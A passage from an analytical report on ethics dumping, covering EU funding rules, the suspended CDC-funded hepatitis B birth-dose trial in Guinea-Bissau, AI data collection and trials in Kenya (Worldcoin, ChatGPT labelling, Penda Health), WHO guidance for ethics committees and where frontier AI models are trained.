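The funding rules apply only to recipients of EU grants. In 2016 businesses paid for 56.6% of research and development in the EU, and EU grants cover only part of the rest. Pfizer's trial in Kano, the herpes injections on St Kitts and the cervical screening trials in India would all have fallen outside the rules, because American companies, a government agency or a foundation paid for them. The researcher's nationality makes no difference, so a Danish-led trial with American funding, such as the hepatitis B vaccine trial planned for Guinea-Bissau, doesn't go through the EU's review.

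Researchers can also avoid EU review by finding other funding. If the university in Lisbon disliked the assessors' answer, it could withdraw its proposal and ask a private foundation to pay for the placebo trial. Zambia's committee would still have to approve the trial, and the university's own committee might object. A team could even keep its EU grant and pay for the controversial part of the work from another source, since the test covers only activities within the grant.

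Under EU medicines law, a company that wants EU-wide approval for a drug must declare that its trials outside the EU met ethical requirements equivalent to the EU's own. Regulators can refuse to rely on trials that did not. Like the FDA's rule on foreign data, this requirement applies only after participants have taken the drug.

National governments could close part of the gap by attaching the same test to their own grants. In September 2021 the Council of the European Union, where member states' ministers meet, invited governments to apply the Code. The invitation is not binding, but the Dutch, Polish and Estonian funders have adopted the Code.

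Journals reach more researchers than any funder, because privately funded researchers also want to publish. Nature Portfolio's adoption of the code in 2022 may therefore matter more than another university's. But editors can judge only what authors tell them, as *Nature*'s editors found with the Shanghai gene-editing team's paper.

### European judgement and host countries

A Zambian scientist might fairly ask why Portuguese or Swedish law should decide whether a trial can go ahead when her own country's reviewers have approved it, and Europe's record in Africa does not make the question easier to answer.

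Schroeder and colleagues reply partly that people from the countries concerned helped to draft the Code, and that under Article 8 research should not take place if the two sides can't agree on an acceptable way to do it. They also argue that the four values are part of morality itself rather than specifically European. They reject a milder kind of relativism, from the philosopher David Wong, as a basis for the Code. Wong thinks that every morality serves to regulate conflict but that no single one is true, and they argue that this shared purpose does not show that any particular value holds everywhere.

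The consultation was unusually broad for an ethics code, but the project's partner organisations came from Europe, India, Kenya and South Africa, with none from Latin America. A more serious problem is that the consultation supports the Code, which people in Nairobi and Cape Town helped to write, but not the permissible-at-home test, which EU lawmakers wrote. Someone can agree that research should be fair and honest without agreeing that it should go ahead only if a European state would allow it.

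A better defence of the test is that it is a condition on Europe's own money. Zambia can still approve the trial and find another funder, and European taxpayers have no duty to pay for research that all their governments forbid. This defence is weaker in a country where foreign grants pay for most medical research, because losing the grant may mean losing the study. Still, if reviewers in the host country can reject a European project, it seems reasonable that its funders can too.

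The test's leniency also helps here, because research passes if even one member state would allow it. The EU therefore does not impose the moral views of its strictest members on other countries, and a practice that all 27 prohibit is less likely to be a matter of local preference. Embryo research is an exception, since the EU won't fund work that destroys human embryos even though some member states allow it, but this funding ban applies within the EU as well as abroad.

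The objection is strongest when local disease changes the balance of risks. Every European committee might refuse to approve a trial of a slightly risky vaccine in European children, who rarely catch the disease, even if the vaccine could save many lives in the host country. Article 14 of the Code would allow an exception, but the regulation does not expressly provide one. Reviewers can avoid wrongly rejecting such a trial only by asking what a European committee would decide if children in its own city faced the same disease.

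## The hepatitis B vaccine trial planned for Guinea-Bissau

In December 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) announced a grant of about $1.6 million to the University of Southern Denmark for a vaccine trial on newborns in Guinea-Bissau, a very poor country in West Africa. Half the babies would get a hepatitis B vaccine at birth and the other half six weeks later. The EU's test of whether a trial would be allowed in Europe did not apply, because this trial had no EU funding. Guinea-Bissau's ethics committee approved the trial twice, but the government stopped it before any baby joined.

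Hepatitis B is a virus that attacks the liver. A mother can pass it to her baby during birth, and about 90% of babies who catch it carry it for life. Between 15% and 25% of people with chronic infections die early of liver cancer or liver failure, according to *Guinea-Bissau officials stop CDC-funded hepatitis B vaccine trial*, an article from CIDRAP, an infectious disease news service at the University of Minnesota. The World Health Organization (WHO) recommends a first dose of vaccine within 24 hours of birth. Guinea-Bissau gives the first dose at six weeks, too late for a baby who caught the virus from its mother. In 2024 the country decided to add a birth dose by 2028.

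### What the researchers wanted to find out

The trial team worked at the Bandim Health Project, a research centre in the capital, Bissau, that the Danish university runs with Guinea-Bissau's health ministry. The centre has collected data on the local population since 1978. Its researchers believe that vaccines have "non-specific effects", meaning they make a child better or worse at fighting unrelated infections. Their best evidence concerns BCG, the tuberculosis vaccine. Across three of their trials, underweight newborns who got BCG soon after birth were 38% less likely to die in their first weeks. The researchers suspect that some other vaccines have the opposite effect. Many scientists dispute the group's work, while anti-vaccine activists and the US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., have championed it, according to CIDRAP's *CDC awards $1.6 million for hepatitis B vaccine study*.

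Bandim Health Project's *The broader health effects of Hepatitis B vaccination at birth* (2026), a protocol dated 16 January, describes the trial's design. The researchers planned to enrol at least 14,500 newborns, mostly at the national hospital in Bissau. Every baby would get BCG and the oral polio vaccine. The mother would then draw a sealed envelope, and half of the envelopes would assign the baby a hepatitis B vaccine as well. All the babies would get the usual hepatitis B doses at 6, 10 and 14 weeks.

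The trial's main outcome was death from any cause, or a hospital admission for infection, in the first six weeks of life. The researchers also planned to count cases of eczema up to age two and to test the mental development of 500 children at age five. The trial would not have tested whether the vaccine prevents hepatitis B, which nobody involved doubted.

Based on an earlier trial, the researchers expected about 4% of the control group to die or go to hospital with an infection. With about 7,200 babies in each group, they would have had an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 5% or a fall to 3.1%. They planned to keep enrolling babies until the health ministry introduced the birth dose or the trial reached 25,000.

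The researchers did not plan to test the mothers for hepatitis B. If a mother already knew she had it, they would leave her baby out of the trial and vaccinate the baby at once. But Guinea-Bissau has no screening programme, so most infected mothers don't know they have it.

### From approval to suspension

The national ethics committee approved the trial on 5 November 2025. The army seized power later that month, and *WHO flags issues with US vaccine trial* (2026), an AFP report in The Express Tribune, described the country as junta-run.

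The public first learned of the American money on 18 December from a notice in the Federal Register (2025), the US government's daily journal. The CDC had accepted an unsolicited proposal without competition and would fund it for five years from 5 January 2026. It said it had found merit in the proposal after an "objective review". According to DT Next's *US awards no-bid contract to Denmark scientists studying hepatitis B vaccine*, the Associated Press learned that the award had not gone through the customary ethics review. The Associated Press also reported that Christine Stabell Benn, one of the team's leaders, was a consultant to a Kennedy-appointed committee that had just voted to end the recommendation that all American newborns receive the birth dose.

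The researchers reply in the Bandim Health Project's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* that they had the idea in 2024 and secured their first funding, from a private foundation, in June 2025, before the American policy changed. This is a good answer to the suspicion that they designed the trial to support Kennedy's policy, but it doesn't explain why the CDC was so keen to pay for the trial.

In January the newsletter Inside Medicine published a leaked protocol for the trial. Scientific American reported that critics compared the plan to the Tuskegee syphilis study because the researchers would not test most of the mothers. The US health department defended the trial as perhaps the only chance to measure the vaccine's overall effects.

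Guinea-Bissau then suspended the trial. Graphic Online's *Why a US-funded vaccine trial on babies was cancelled in Guinea-Bissau* (2026), a BBC report, says that the government prohibited hepatitis B vaccine trials involving children that month and asked the Africa Centres for Disease Control and Prevention (Africa CDC), the African Union's health agency, for experts to help evaluate the study. Particle.news' *Guinea-Bissau Halts U.S.-Backed Hepatitis B Newborn Trial for Ethics Review* reports officials as saying that the ethics committee's six members had not met to examine the protocol and lacked the resources they needed. The claim that they had not met is hard to reconcile with a numbered approval from November, unless somebody issued it without a meeting. The new government also had an obvious interest in faulting a decision made before the coup.

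The WHO published its objections to the trial on 13 February. Guinea-Bissau's foreign minister then told Reuters that the trial would not happen. The Danish university also put it on hold.

### How many infections to expect

News reports usually gave the infection rate in Guinea-Bissau as nearly one in five. The figure comes from a survey in Bissau between 2014 and 2016, which found the virus in 18.7% of adults but only 15% of women. At the rate for women, roughly 1,050 of the about 7,000 babies in the delayed group would have had an infected mother. At a rate of one in five, the number would have been 1,400.

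How many of those babies would catch the virus is much less certain, because the risk depends on how much virus is in the mother's blood. CIDRAP's figure of "up to 90%" is a worst case. The table shows three possible rates for 1,050 exposed babies, assuming that a birth dose prevents 72% of infections from mothers. The 72% figure comes from a review of earlier trials that the researchers cite in their protocol.

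| Exposed babies who catch the virus without a birth dose | Infections in the delayed group | Infections a birth dose would prevent |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 105 | 76 |
| 30% | 315 | 227 |
| 90% | 945 | 680 |

Two local figures suggest that the top of this range is too high. Before Guinea-Bissau introduced infant hepatitis B vaccination in 2008, a small study found the virus in 21 of 187 children aged 18 months, or 11%. If 15% of mothers had the virus and every infected child caught it from their mother, the transmission rate would have been about 75%. Some children must have caught it from other people, so the actual rate would have been lower. The WHO estimated that about 2% of children under five had the virus in 2020, when vaccination started at six weeks. At that rate, 140 of 7,000 babies would be infected, which on the same assumptions is a transmission rate of about 13%.

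The true number was therefore probably nearer to 100 or 200 than to 900. But the researchers planned the trial on the assumption that 13% of one-year-olds in it would be infected, or about 900 in a group of 7,000, so nobody could be confident of the lower estimate.

At a transmission rate of 10%, the 76 preventable infections would lead to perhaps 10 to 17 early deaths, most of them decades later. At 30%, there would be about 30 to 50. These are slight overestimates of the deaths the trial's vaccine would have prevented, because the team planned to give it when mothers left hospital, or up to a week after birth, rather than within 24 hours.

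### No child gets less than before

The researchers' main defence was that no baby in the trial would get fewer vaccines than national policy provided, and half would get one more. Bandim Health Project's *Response to WHO Statement* (2026) argued that the trial would therefore reduce the number of babies at risk. This was correct, since at a transmission rate of 30% the trial would have prevented about 227 infections compared with no trial. Vaccinating every baby in the trial would have prevented about 227 more. Which number counts depends on whether the trial is compared with no trial or with vaccinating everyone. The zidovudine trials of the 1990s raised the same question about the baseline.

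WHO's *Statement on the Planned Hepatitis B Birth Dose Vaccine Trial in Guinea-Bissau* replies that a lack of resources can't justify withholding proven care in a study. This seems right, and the argument is stronger here than it was for the long and expensive course of zidovudine. The hepatitis B vaccine is a single injection that the team was already buying for the other half of the babies and would have had on hand in the same room. Cost and logistics therefore can't explain why the control group would go without it, and the only possible justification is that the research question required an unvaccinated group.

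The trial team would also have offered babies in both groups BCG and polio vaccines far more often than they are normally available. The national hospital does not give these vaccines at weekends or on public holidays, and smaller clinics typically offer BCG one day a week. This is a real benefit, but the researchers could have provided it in a trial that treated the control group better.

### Equipoise about what?

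The Bandim Health Project's *A Statement on Ethical Questions Raised* accepts that the vaccine prevents hepatitis B. It argues that equipoise requires uncertainty only about the overall balance of benefits and risks, and that this uncertainty exists. The reason it gives is that there is little good randomised evidence on how the birth dose affects babies' overall health when given with the BCG and polio vaccines in places where many babies die.

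The argument is worth taking seriously because early deaths are common in Bissau. The team expected 1.4% of babies to die within six weeks, which is 98 in a group of 7,000. A health ministry would want to know if the birth dose raised that number by a quarter, because it would then kill about 25 babies in six weeks, possibly more than it would save from liver disease over a lifetime.

But there has to be some reason to expect such an effect. The WHO found no credible sign of danger that would justify exposing babies to the virus, after more than 30 years of use in over 115 countries. The researchers' evidence was two observational studies from West Africa, which linked hepatitis B doses later in infancy to worse overall health, particularly in girls. Children who get their vaccines on time differ from those who don't in many ways, so such studies can easily mislead, and neither concerned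 the birth dose. The evidence on brain development was weaker still. The protocol cites speculation about aluminium in vaccines alongside a Danish study of 1.2 million children that found no link. (The Danish children got their first dose at three months, so the study can't rule out an effect at birth.)

The researchers also took their critics' disagreement as a sign of real uncertainty, since some said the trial deprived babies of a vital vaccine and others said it exposed them to a harmful one. This isn't a good argument, because members of the public disagree about nearly every vaccine, whatever the experts think.

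The larger problem is that there was no equipoise for the babies of infected mothers, and the protocol shows that the researchers knew it. They would have vaccinated the baby of a known carrier immediately, without waiting to learn about non-specific effects. The only difference for the 1,050 exposed babies in the delayed group was that nobody had tested their mothers.

### Why not test the mothers?

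In Inside Medicine's *A newly revised protocol of the CDC-funded Hepatitis B vaccine trial*, David Boulware, who designs clinical trials at the University of Minnesota, called the harm to these babies foreseeable and thought the team could avoid it by testing every mother. This would hardly have slowed the trial. To find 14,500 babies of uninfected mothers, the team would have had to give about 17,000 women a finger-prick blood test.

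The researchers replied that testing creates duties they could not meet. A woman who learned that she had hepatitis B might need antiviral drugs for years, and her older children might have it too, in a country that could not guarantee care for any of them. This is a real difficulty, but her newborn could still have had the vaccine that day, even if she went untreated. The team had also planned a side study to test about 250 women who had just given birth and offer the vaccine to the babies of those who were infected. It is hard to see why this was acceptable for those women but not for the rest.

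The WHO also objected that the trial did not need an untreated group. The researchers have the better case on this point, because finding out whether the birth dose affects other illnesses requires comparing babies who get it with babies who don't. But the trial could have excluded babies whose mothers had the virus from that comparison.

Another objection was that the lack of a placebo could bias the trial. Mothers would know which group their baby was in, and a worried mother might take a feverish baby to hospital sooner. Hospital admissions were part of the main outcome, so this could distort it, although it would matter less for deaths. The researchers said that the staff assessing outcomes would not know which group each baby was in, and that Guinea-Bissau's ethics committee did not allow saline injections in newborns. They offered to consider vitamin K as the comparison instead.

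The January protocol also said the trial would follow the Declaration of Helsinki, but a lifelong infection that can cause liver cancer is the kind of serious harm that the declaration's placebo clause rules out. The researchers answered that experts have debated the clause for decades and that local conditions must be taken into account. Experts have debated it, but local conditions did not prevent the researchers from testing the mothers.

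### A safer protocol and the end of the trial

The researchers eventually changed the design. Bandim Health Project's *HBV-NSE trial protocol* (2026), dated 4 August, adds a placebo and hepatitis B and HIV tests for the mothers. If the team kept its earlier rule of vaccinating the babies of known carriers at once, nearly all of the 1,050 exposed babies would have got the vaccine at birth. A few would still have been at risk, because a test could miss their mother's infection or they could catch the virus from someone else before they were six weeks old.

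This affects whether the trial counts as ethics dumping. Most European countries give the birth dose only to babies whose mothers have hepatitis B. A control group of babies whose mothers had tested negative would therefore have received roughly the same care as most European babies, although in a city where the virus is far more common. The August version is thus much harder to call dumping than the January version, which would have left exposed babies without a vaccine that Europe gives them. The January version fits the TRUST criteria well, except that it never started and harmed nobody.

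Guinea-Bissau's ethics committee approved the revised plan on 14 July. (The August text is from three weeks later, so the committee may have seen a slightly different version.) The Danish university's research ethics committee gave a positive assessment on 30 September, but the university's executive board had decided in April that the committee's assessments would not be binding. The dean of health sciences, Jakob Grauslund, made the formal decision to approve the trial on 7 October. He said in CIDRAP's *Hepatitis B vaccine study condemned as unethical wins approval from Danish university* that Guinea-Bissau's government had not yet authorised the study, which could not begin without that authorisation.

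On 13 October the health minister, Quinhin Nantote, denied that his ministry had authorised the trial. He said the January suspension was still in force and that he had learned from the media that the study might go ahead. His account is consistent with Grauslund's earlier statement that the authorisation was missing, but it suggests that nobody had told the minister how far the plans had got.

Police searched the Bandim Health Project's offices on 19 October and seized hepatitis B vaccines meant for children. The police said the seizure did not in itself show anything wrong with the vaccines, according to EconoTimes' *Researcher Says Guinea-Bissau Newborn Hepatitis B Trial Will Not Proceed* (2026). The seizure also doesn't show that the trial had begun, since a team waiting for permission could have bought supplies in advance. By 22 October the lead researcher, Frederik Schaltz-Buchholzer,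 had said that the trial would not go ahead because it lacked government approval. The government confirmed its refusal on 23 October, according to KOACI's *Guinée-Bissau* (2026). On 5 November, a year after the first ethics approval, News Made Clear's *Guinea-Bissau rejects US-funded hepatitis B vaccine trial* (2026) reported that the university said nobody had enrolled.

### Which check worked

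Ethics committees approved this trial, but a government stopped it. Guinea-Bissau's committee approved the January design even though that design left the babies of untested mothers at risk. The committee may have accepted the argument from national policy or, if the officials were right, never discussed the protocol.

Ethics review in Denmark did not stop the original plan either. The January protocol mentions only the Guinean approval, although the Declaration of Helsinki calls for review in the sponsor's country as well. The Danish university paused the trial after the outcry. Its ethics committee gave a positive assessment, but of a version that already met some of the critics' main objections, so it is impossible to know whether the committee would have rejected the original.

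Of the bodies with the power to stop the trial, only the health ministry used it. CIDRAP's *CDC-funded hep B vaccine study in Africa suspended pending review, officials say* describes how Guinea-Bissau required separate clearances from the medicines regulator, the ethics committee and the government, so ethics approval alone was not enough to start the injections. But a ministry's veto is a crude check. This one blocked the safer version of the trial as well as the first, and the government does not seem to have published a scientific assessment of either. A ministry that wanted American money more could have let the first version through.

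Africa CDC's influence is hard to judge. The government asked for its experts in January, but the agency does not seem to have published any findings, and one of its officials said little about the trial at a press conference in October.

The WHO probably influenced the trial's design more than its suspension, since it had no power to forbid the trial and issued its statement after the suspension. In January, its staff talked to the researchers about testing the mothers and using a different comparison, and the revised protocol included both changes. The WHO's objections also made it harder to describe the suspension as merely political.

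The suspension depended on publicity. The WHO's representative in Guinea-Bissau, Walter Kazadi Mulombo, told the BBC that his office became concerned when it received questions about the study and could not find a public protocol. People asked because journalists had seen the CDC's notice in the Federal Register. The government suspended the trial within weeks of that notice, before any baby had enrolled. By contrast, the public learned what Pfizer had done in Kano only years after the children left hospital.

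That was partly luck. Two private foundations were also paying for the trial, and a private grant requires no notice in the Federal Register. If they had paid for all of it, the team might have started in January 2026 with a valid ethics approval and no public attention. Requiring sponsors to publish the full protocol before they enrol anyone would make public scrutiny depend less on who pays for a trial.

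The dispute may also have sped up the vaccine's introduction. Mulombo said officials were considering introducing the birth dose in the first quarter of 2027 instead of 2028. If they do, the researchers will lose the period without a birth dose that their trial needed. They could still learn something about the dose's overall effects if the ministry can't supply every clinic at once. The ministry could draw lots to decide which districts start first, and the researchers could compare the babies' health without holding back any vaccine that was ready to use.

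## AI data collection and product trials in poorer countries

Like drug companies, AI developers need people, because they collect personal data to train their models, pay workers to label it, and test finished products on the public. Companies have done all of this in Kenya, with local review that ranged from careful to almost nonexistent.

In 2019 the philosopher Luciano Floridi defined digital ethics dumping as doing research on digital products abroad in ways that would be unacceptable at home, and then bringing the results back. In his example, a company trains face recognition software on personal data in a country with weak privacy law, in a way that EU law would forbid, and then sells the software in the EU without penalty. He compares this to allowing imports of genetically modified crops in countries that ban growing them.

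Drug regulators can refuse data from an unethical trial, but most software needs no approval, and a buyer can't tell from a trained model whose data went into it. *Ethics dumping in artificial intelligence*, by Bélisle-Pipon and Victor, uses "ethics dumping" in a different sense, to mean developers and regulators leaving users to deal with the ethical problems of AI products.

### Does EU law push data collection to Africa?

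*Accounting for EU external effects* (van Kolfschooten, Parwani and Perehudoff, 2026) argues that strict European rules may be encouraging this kind of dumping. Medical AI needs large numbers of patient records. The EU's data protection regulation forbids the use of health data unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent. The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, sets quality requirements for training data. European hospitals also keep their records in incompatible formats and charge a lot for them. According to the paper, these obstacles give developers a reason to collect data in poorer countries instead, particularly in sub-Saharan Africa.

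These sources document the gap in the law better than they document any movement of data. The AI Act requires training data for high-risk systems to be relevant and representative, but it doesn't require that people abroad consented to its collection. EU rules on medical devices require clinical investigations to follow the Declaration of Helsinki, but they don't require this of data collection through a health app.

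The EU's General Data Protection Regulation covers personal data that a company processes through an office in the EU, wherever the people in the data live, so a Berlin company that trains a model on Kenyan patients' records has to comply. An American company that collects the records and trains the model outside the EU generally does not have to, even if it later sells the model to hospitals in Berlin.

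There is little evidence that EU law has moved data collection to poorer countries. Van Kolfschooten and colleagues describe three patterns, but acknowledge that two do not result directly from EU rules. In one, foreign companies build internet infrastructure, such as Facebook's Free Basics, which offered free access to selected websites in more than 20 African countries. Facebook launched it there in 2016, two years before the EU's data protection regulation took effect. In the other, AI tools designed for rich countries are exported to Africa.

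Their argument depends on the third pattern, the large-scale collection of Africans' personal data. They write that its full extent is "difficult to trace" because developers keep their data sources and contracts secret. That is a fair explanation, but they don't identify a company that moved its data collection to Africa because of EU law. They infer their conclusion mainly from incentives and the history of drug trials.

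The need for representative data can also discourage companies from collecting data only in poorer countries. One breast cancer detection tool was reported to be less effective in sub-Saharan Africa than in rich countries. A tool trained only on African patients could be just as unreliable in Portugal, and it would struggle to meet the EU AI Act's requirement for representative data. African data is therefore most useful to companies that want their products to work for all populations.

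Their main proposal would address the importing half of Floridi's definition. The EU would let an AI system onto its market only if the developer had collected the data ethically, wherever that took place. Like the EU's existing condition for drug trials abroad, this requirement would apply only after the company had the data. They also worry that Europe would be imposing its own standards on Africa, so they suggest international rules that give communities that supply data a share of the benefits.

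### Worldcoin's iris scans

Worldcoin, a project co-founded by OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, scans people's irises with a metal sphere called the Orb. The scan produces a code that is supposed to prove that an online account belongs to a real person and is that person's only account. Worldcoin wanted its product to work on everyone. The company behind it, Tools for Humanity, is based in San Francisco and has a German subsidiary in Bavaria. It used scans from its early tests to train its iris recognition software.

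When the project officially launched in July 2023, Kenyans queued for hours in Nairobi to exchange a scan for cryptocurrency worth about $50. The government suspended the scans in early August, by which time about 350,000 Kenyans had signed up. Kenya's data protection office had already told the company in May to stop.

In May 2025 Kenya's High Court ruled that the company had collected the data unlawfully, because it had not properly assessed the privacy risks beforehand, as Kenyan law requires, and because the offer of cryptocurrency meant that people had not consented freely. The court gave the company seven days to delete the data under the regulator's supervision. Deleting a scan does not undo its effect on software already trained on it.

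The relevant home rule is the EU's data protection regulation, because the company has a Bavarian subsidiary and the United States has no general federal law on biometric data. For iris scans, the regulation requires explicit, freely given consent and a risk assessment. Kenya's 2019 data protection law is very similar, so the company gained little from any difference in the written rules.

Tools for Humanity didn't gain much from weaker enforcement either. It was scanning irises in Europe at the same time, and Kenya stopped the company in August 2023, seven months before Spain and Portugal did. In December 2024, the Bavarian regulator ordered it to delete some of its data, a decision it appealed. The company says participation is voluntary and that it deletes iris images by default.

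The case for calling this ethics dumping is therefore weaker than it first appears, since the company treated Kenyans and Germans much the same. One difference is that $50 puts far more pressure on someone without a steady job in Nairobi than on most people in Munich. Another is that the company didn't offer the cryptocurrency to Americans until 2025 because of uncertainty over American financial rules, though those rules protect investors rather than people having their eyes scanned.

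### Labelling disturbing text for ChatGPT

In late 2021 OpenAI hired Sama, a San Francisco company with an office in Nairobi, to help train a filter that would keep harmful text out of ChatGPT. Kenyan workers read and labelled descriptions of child sexual abuse, torture and suicide. Time magazine reported in January 2023 that they took home between $1.32 and $2 an hour, while OpenAI's contracts paid Sama $12.50 an hour. Some said the work had left them traumatised. Sama replied that its fee also had to cover other costs and that workers could see counsellors, but workers told Time that this help was inadequate. OpenAI said that somebody has to classify harmful text to make AI systems safe. That is true, but it doesn't explain why the workers couldn't have had better care.

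No American law forbids paying adults to read such text, and American companies employ people in the United States to do similar work. The wages would have been illegal there, where the federal minimum is $7.25 an hour, but paying local wages abroad is ordinary offshoring. The clearest difference is in what workers could do if the work harmed their health. In 2020 Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle a lawsuit by American content moderators who said the work had damaged their mental health.

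No court seems to have ruled on the ChatGPT work, though former workers petitioned Kenya's parliament in July 2023 to investigate it. The closest ruling concerns people who moderated Facebook posts for Sama in Nairobi. Facebook's owner, Meta, argued that Kenyan courts had no power over it, but in September 2024 Kenya's Court of Appeal let the moderators' cases go ahead. Their lawyers later submitted a psychiatrist's diagnoses of post-traumatic stress disorder in more than 140 of them. The ruling decided only that the moderators could sue in Kenya, not whether Meta had wronged them. That still helps workers in Kenya, because the US Supreme Court has closed American courts to most foreigners' claims under the Alien Tort Statute.

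Companies usually treat data labelling as employment rather than research, so no ethics committee reviews it. For health projects, WHO's *Artificial intelligence-related health research* (2026) advises researchers not to assume that work with data labellers needs no ethics review, and to tell the committee whenever they use labellers. It also advises them to check how the firms that supply labellers treat them. This would help, but an ethics committee has little control over wages or sick leave. Labour law is probably the better remedy, and WHO also urges governments to extend labour protections to these workers.

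### The AI assistant at Penda Health

A study at Penda Health, a chain of 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, is an example of an AI trial with local review. Most patients there see clinical officers, who study for three years and then spend a year as supervised interns. Penda built a tool called AI Consult, which uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to check the officers' notes during a visit, though the officers still make every decision. The tool shows a green mark if it finds no problem, a yellow mark if it has advice, and a red alert that the officer must acknowledge before continuing.

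*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) describes a trial in which Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at 15 clinics from 30 January to 18 April 2025. The 57 clinicians with the tool handled 20,589 of the visits studied, and the 49 without it handled 18,990. (The total is slightly below the 39,849 visits given in the paper's summary.) A panel of 108 doctors, 29 of them from Kenya, then rated a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had used the tool.

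After a one-month introductory period, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. That is about one fewer diagnostic error for every 18 visits. The benefit to patients was less clear. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

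OpenAI paid for the study, took part in the analysis and selected the doctors who rated the visits. A second trial, which began four days after the first ended, is therefore a useful check. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of 9,691 patients at all 16 clinics. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0% of the others, not a significant difference. A panel of experts reviewed 1,000 of the red alerts and judged the advice unsafe or inappropriate in 42, but found no serious harm caused by the tool. The tool seems to improve clinicians' notes and decisions, but nobody has yet shown that it makes patients healthier.

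The ethics committee of AMREF Health Africa, a Nairobi-based health organisation, approved the first study, and Kenya's national research commission licensed it. The health ministry, the national digital health agency and Nairobi County also approved it.

Consent was the study's weakest point. The researchers analysed visits only by patients who had signed Penda's general consent form, which allows research on their records, and the committee decided that they didn't need more specific consent. About a fifth of eligible visits were by patients who hadn't signed the form, and these patients could still see a clinician who was using the tool. An American committee might well have accepted this too, since American rules allow committees to waive individual consent for some low-risk research. In the second trial, researchers asked each patient or guardian for written consent before the visit.

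The first study meets one of the TRUST criteria for ethics dumping, the first, because an American company worked with a partner in a middle-income country. It does not meet the others. There is no obvious reason the United States would have prohibited a similar study. The control group received Penda's usual care, so nobody lost a treatment they would otherwise have had. Unlike the women in the Mumbai screening trial, these patients did not go without something already known to save lives.

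There was also a good reason to run the study in Nairobi, because Penda had designed the tool for Kenyan guidelines and for clinical officers who often work without a doctor to consult. A trial in Boston could not have shown whether it helped them. OpenAI gained publicity and evidence about its model, but a sponsor does not wrong participants merely by benefiting from a study. The judgement would be different if OpenAI had used Penda's patients to test an unproven tool for American hospitals because American committees had refused to allow the test.

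### What the WHO asks of ethics committees

The Penda studies went through ethics review partly because a health provider ran the clinics. According to a WHO report launched on 21 September 2026, technology companies often don't submit their health research to ethics committees. Some rely on internal committees or pay commercial ones. Others use data in ways that the law doesn't treat as research on people.

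The report's recommendations are not binding. It suggests that committees recruit members who understand AI and require researchers to submit more information than they usually do:

- an assessment of the project's risks, with reasons
- an assessment of its wider effects, including on fairness and the environment
- details of the data used to train and test the system, with the results of any tests for bias

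Committees could also include a representative of patients or data labellers when a project affects them. When a study uses social media in several countries, the first committee to review it should consider whether committees elsewhere need to approve it too, for example if it poses more than minimal risk.

Countries with little AI research could set up one specialised national committee or share a regional one. This makes sense for a country such as Guinea-Bissau, where officials said the existing committee lacked resources. The WHO acknowledges that many committees depend on volunteers and could not review every AI study, so it wants funders, journals and the bodies that control access to health data to share the work.

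The report recommends that committees identify cases of ethics dumping and take "concrete steps to restrict or discourage such practices", but it doesn't specify the steps. A committee in Nairobi could start by asking a foreign company whether a committee in the company's home country had reviewed the same plan, and what it decided.

The report covers only health research, so the Worldcoin scans and the labelling for ChatGPT would mostly fall outside it. Even in health research, committees can review only the projects that are sent to them. The WHO wants governments to check that companies' internal committees are independent, which would require laws that many countries don't yet have.

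## Where frontier AI models are trained and tested, and which laws follow them

A company can train and test a frontier AI model in the United States or Europe without asking an ethics committee, because most of this work has no human participants. (China is a partial exception, because its 2023 ethics rules require review of some AI systems.) A developer that moved abroad would therefore mainly escape its home country's AI laws, most of which took effect after mid-2025. It would not need to move to avoid its own safety policy, because it can rewrite that policy at home.

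### Moving a training run and moving a test

Training a frontier model takes huge numbers of specialised chips, usually graphics processing units (GPUs), and enough electricity to run them for months. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, put the computation used to train OpenAI's GPT-4 at about 10,000 times that used for GPT-2, released four years earlier. He projected that a training run in 2030 could use 5 gigawatts, as much as a city of a million people, after hundreds of billions of dollars of investment. He thought so few companies could afford this that governments would need to watch only five to ten. The projection assumes that progress keeps depending on more computing power. Better training methods, or ways to spread one run over many sites, would let more companies train frontier models in more places.

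Tests of a finished model are much easier to move than training. Training produces a file of numbers called the model's weights. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, and a 10-gigabit connection can send that to another continent in about 15 minutes. One or two servers can then run a copy. A test with thousands of copies working at once needs many more chips, but usually far fewer than the training did.

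The risk of theft is probably the main deterrent to sending model weights abroad, because every extra site gives thieves another place to try. Belfield cites a 2024 study by the research organisation RAND to argue that no AI company's security was yet likely to stop criminal gangs or the company's own insiders.

An engineer in San Francisco can start a training run in Abu Dhabi from her desk. The chips, the staff and the company's headquarters can be in three different countries, and the laws of any of those countries may apply.

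### Where the chips are

The United States had about three quarters of the world's GPU cluster performance in 2025, and China about 15%, according to figures from the research group Epoch AI cited in *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026). These shares are rough because Epoch estimated that its data covered only 10–20% of the world total. The paper also cites a 2024 study that found public cloud data centres with GPUs in only 30 countries. Most countries therefore could not host a frontier training run, however lenient their laws.

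Gulf states are trying to join the countries where frontier AI models can be trained. In May 2025 OpenAI and several partners announced a 1-gigawatt data centre in Abu Dhabi, within a planned 5-gigawatt campus, and Saudi Arabia set up a state-owned AI company, Humain, to build data centres of its own. In Asia, developers have built many data centres in the Malaysian state of Johor, next to Singapore, where land and power are cheaper. Some Chinese developers train models in data centres abroad. Cheap energy and government investment explain most of the Gulf's appeal, so on present evidence this is ordinary offshoring rather than ethics dumping.

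These sites also depend on American chips, which gives the US government a say in who builds them. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department allowed Humain and the Abu Dhabi company G42 each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips, on condition that they met security and reporting requirements. A developer that went to the Gulf to avoid American oversight would still rely on a data centre operator that needed American permission to expand.

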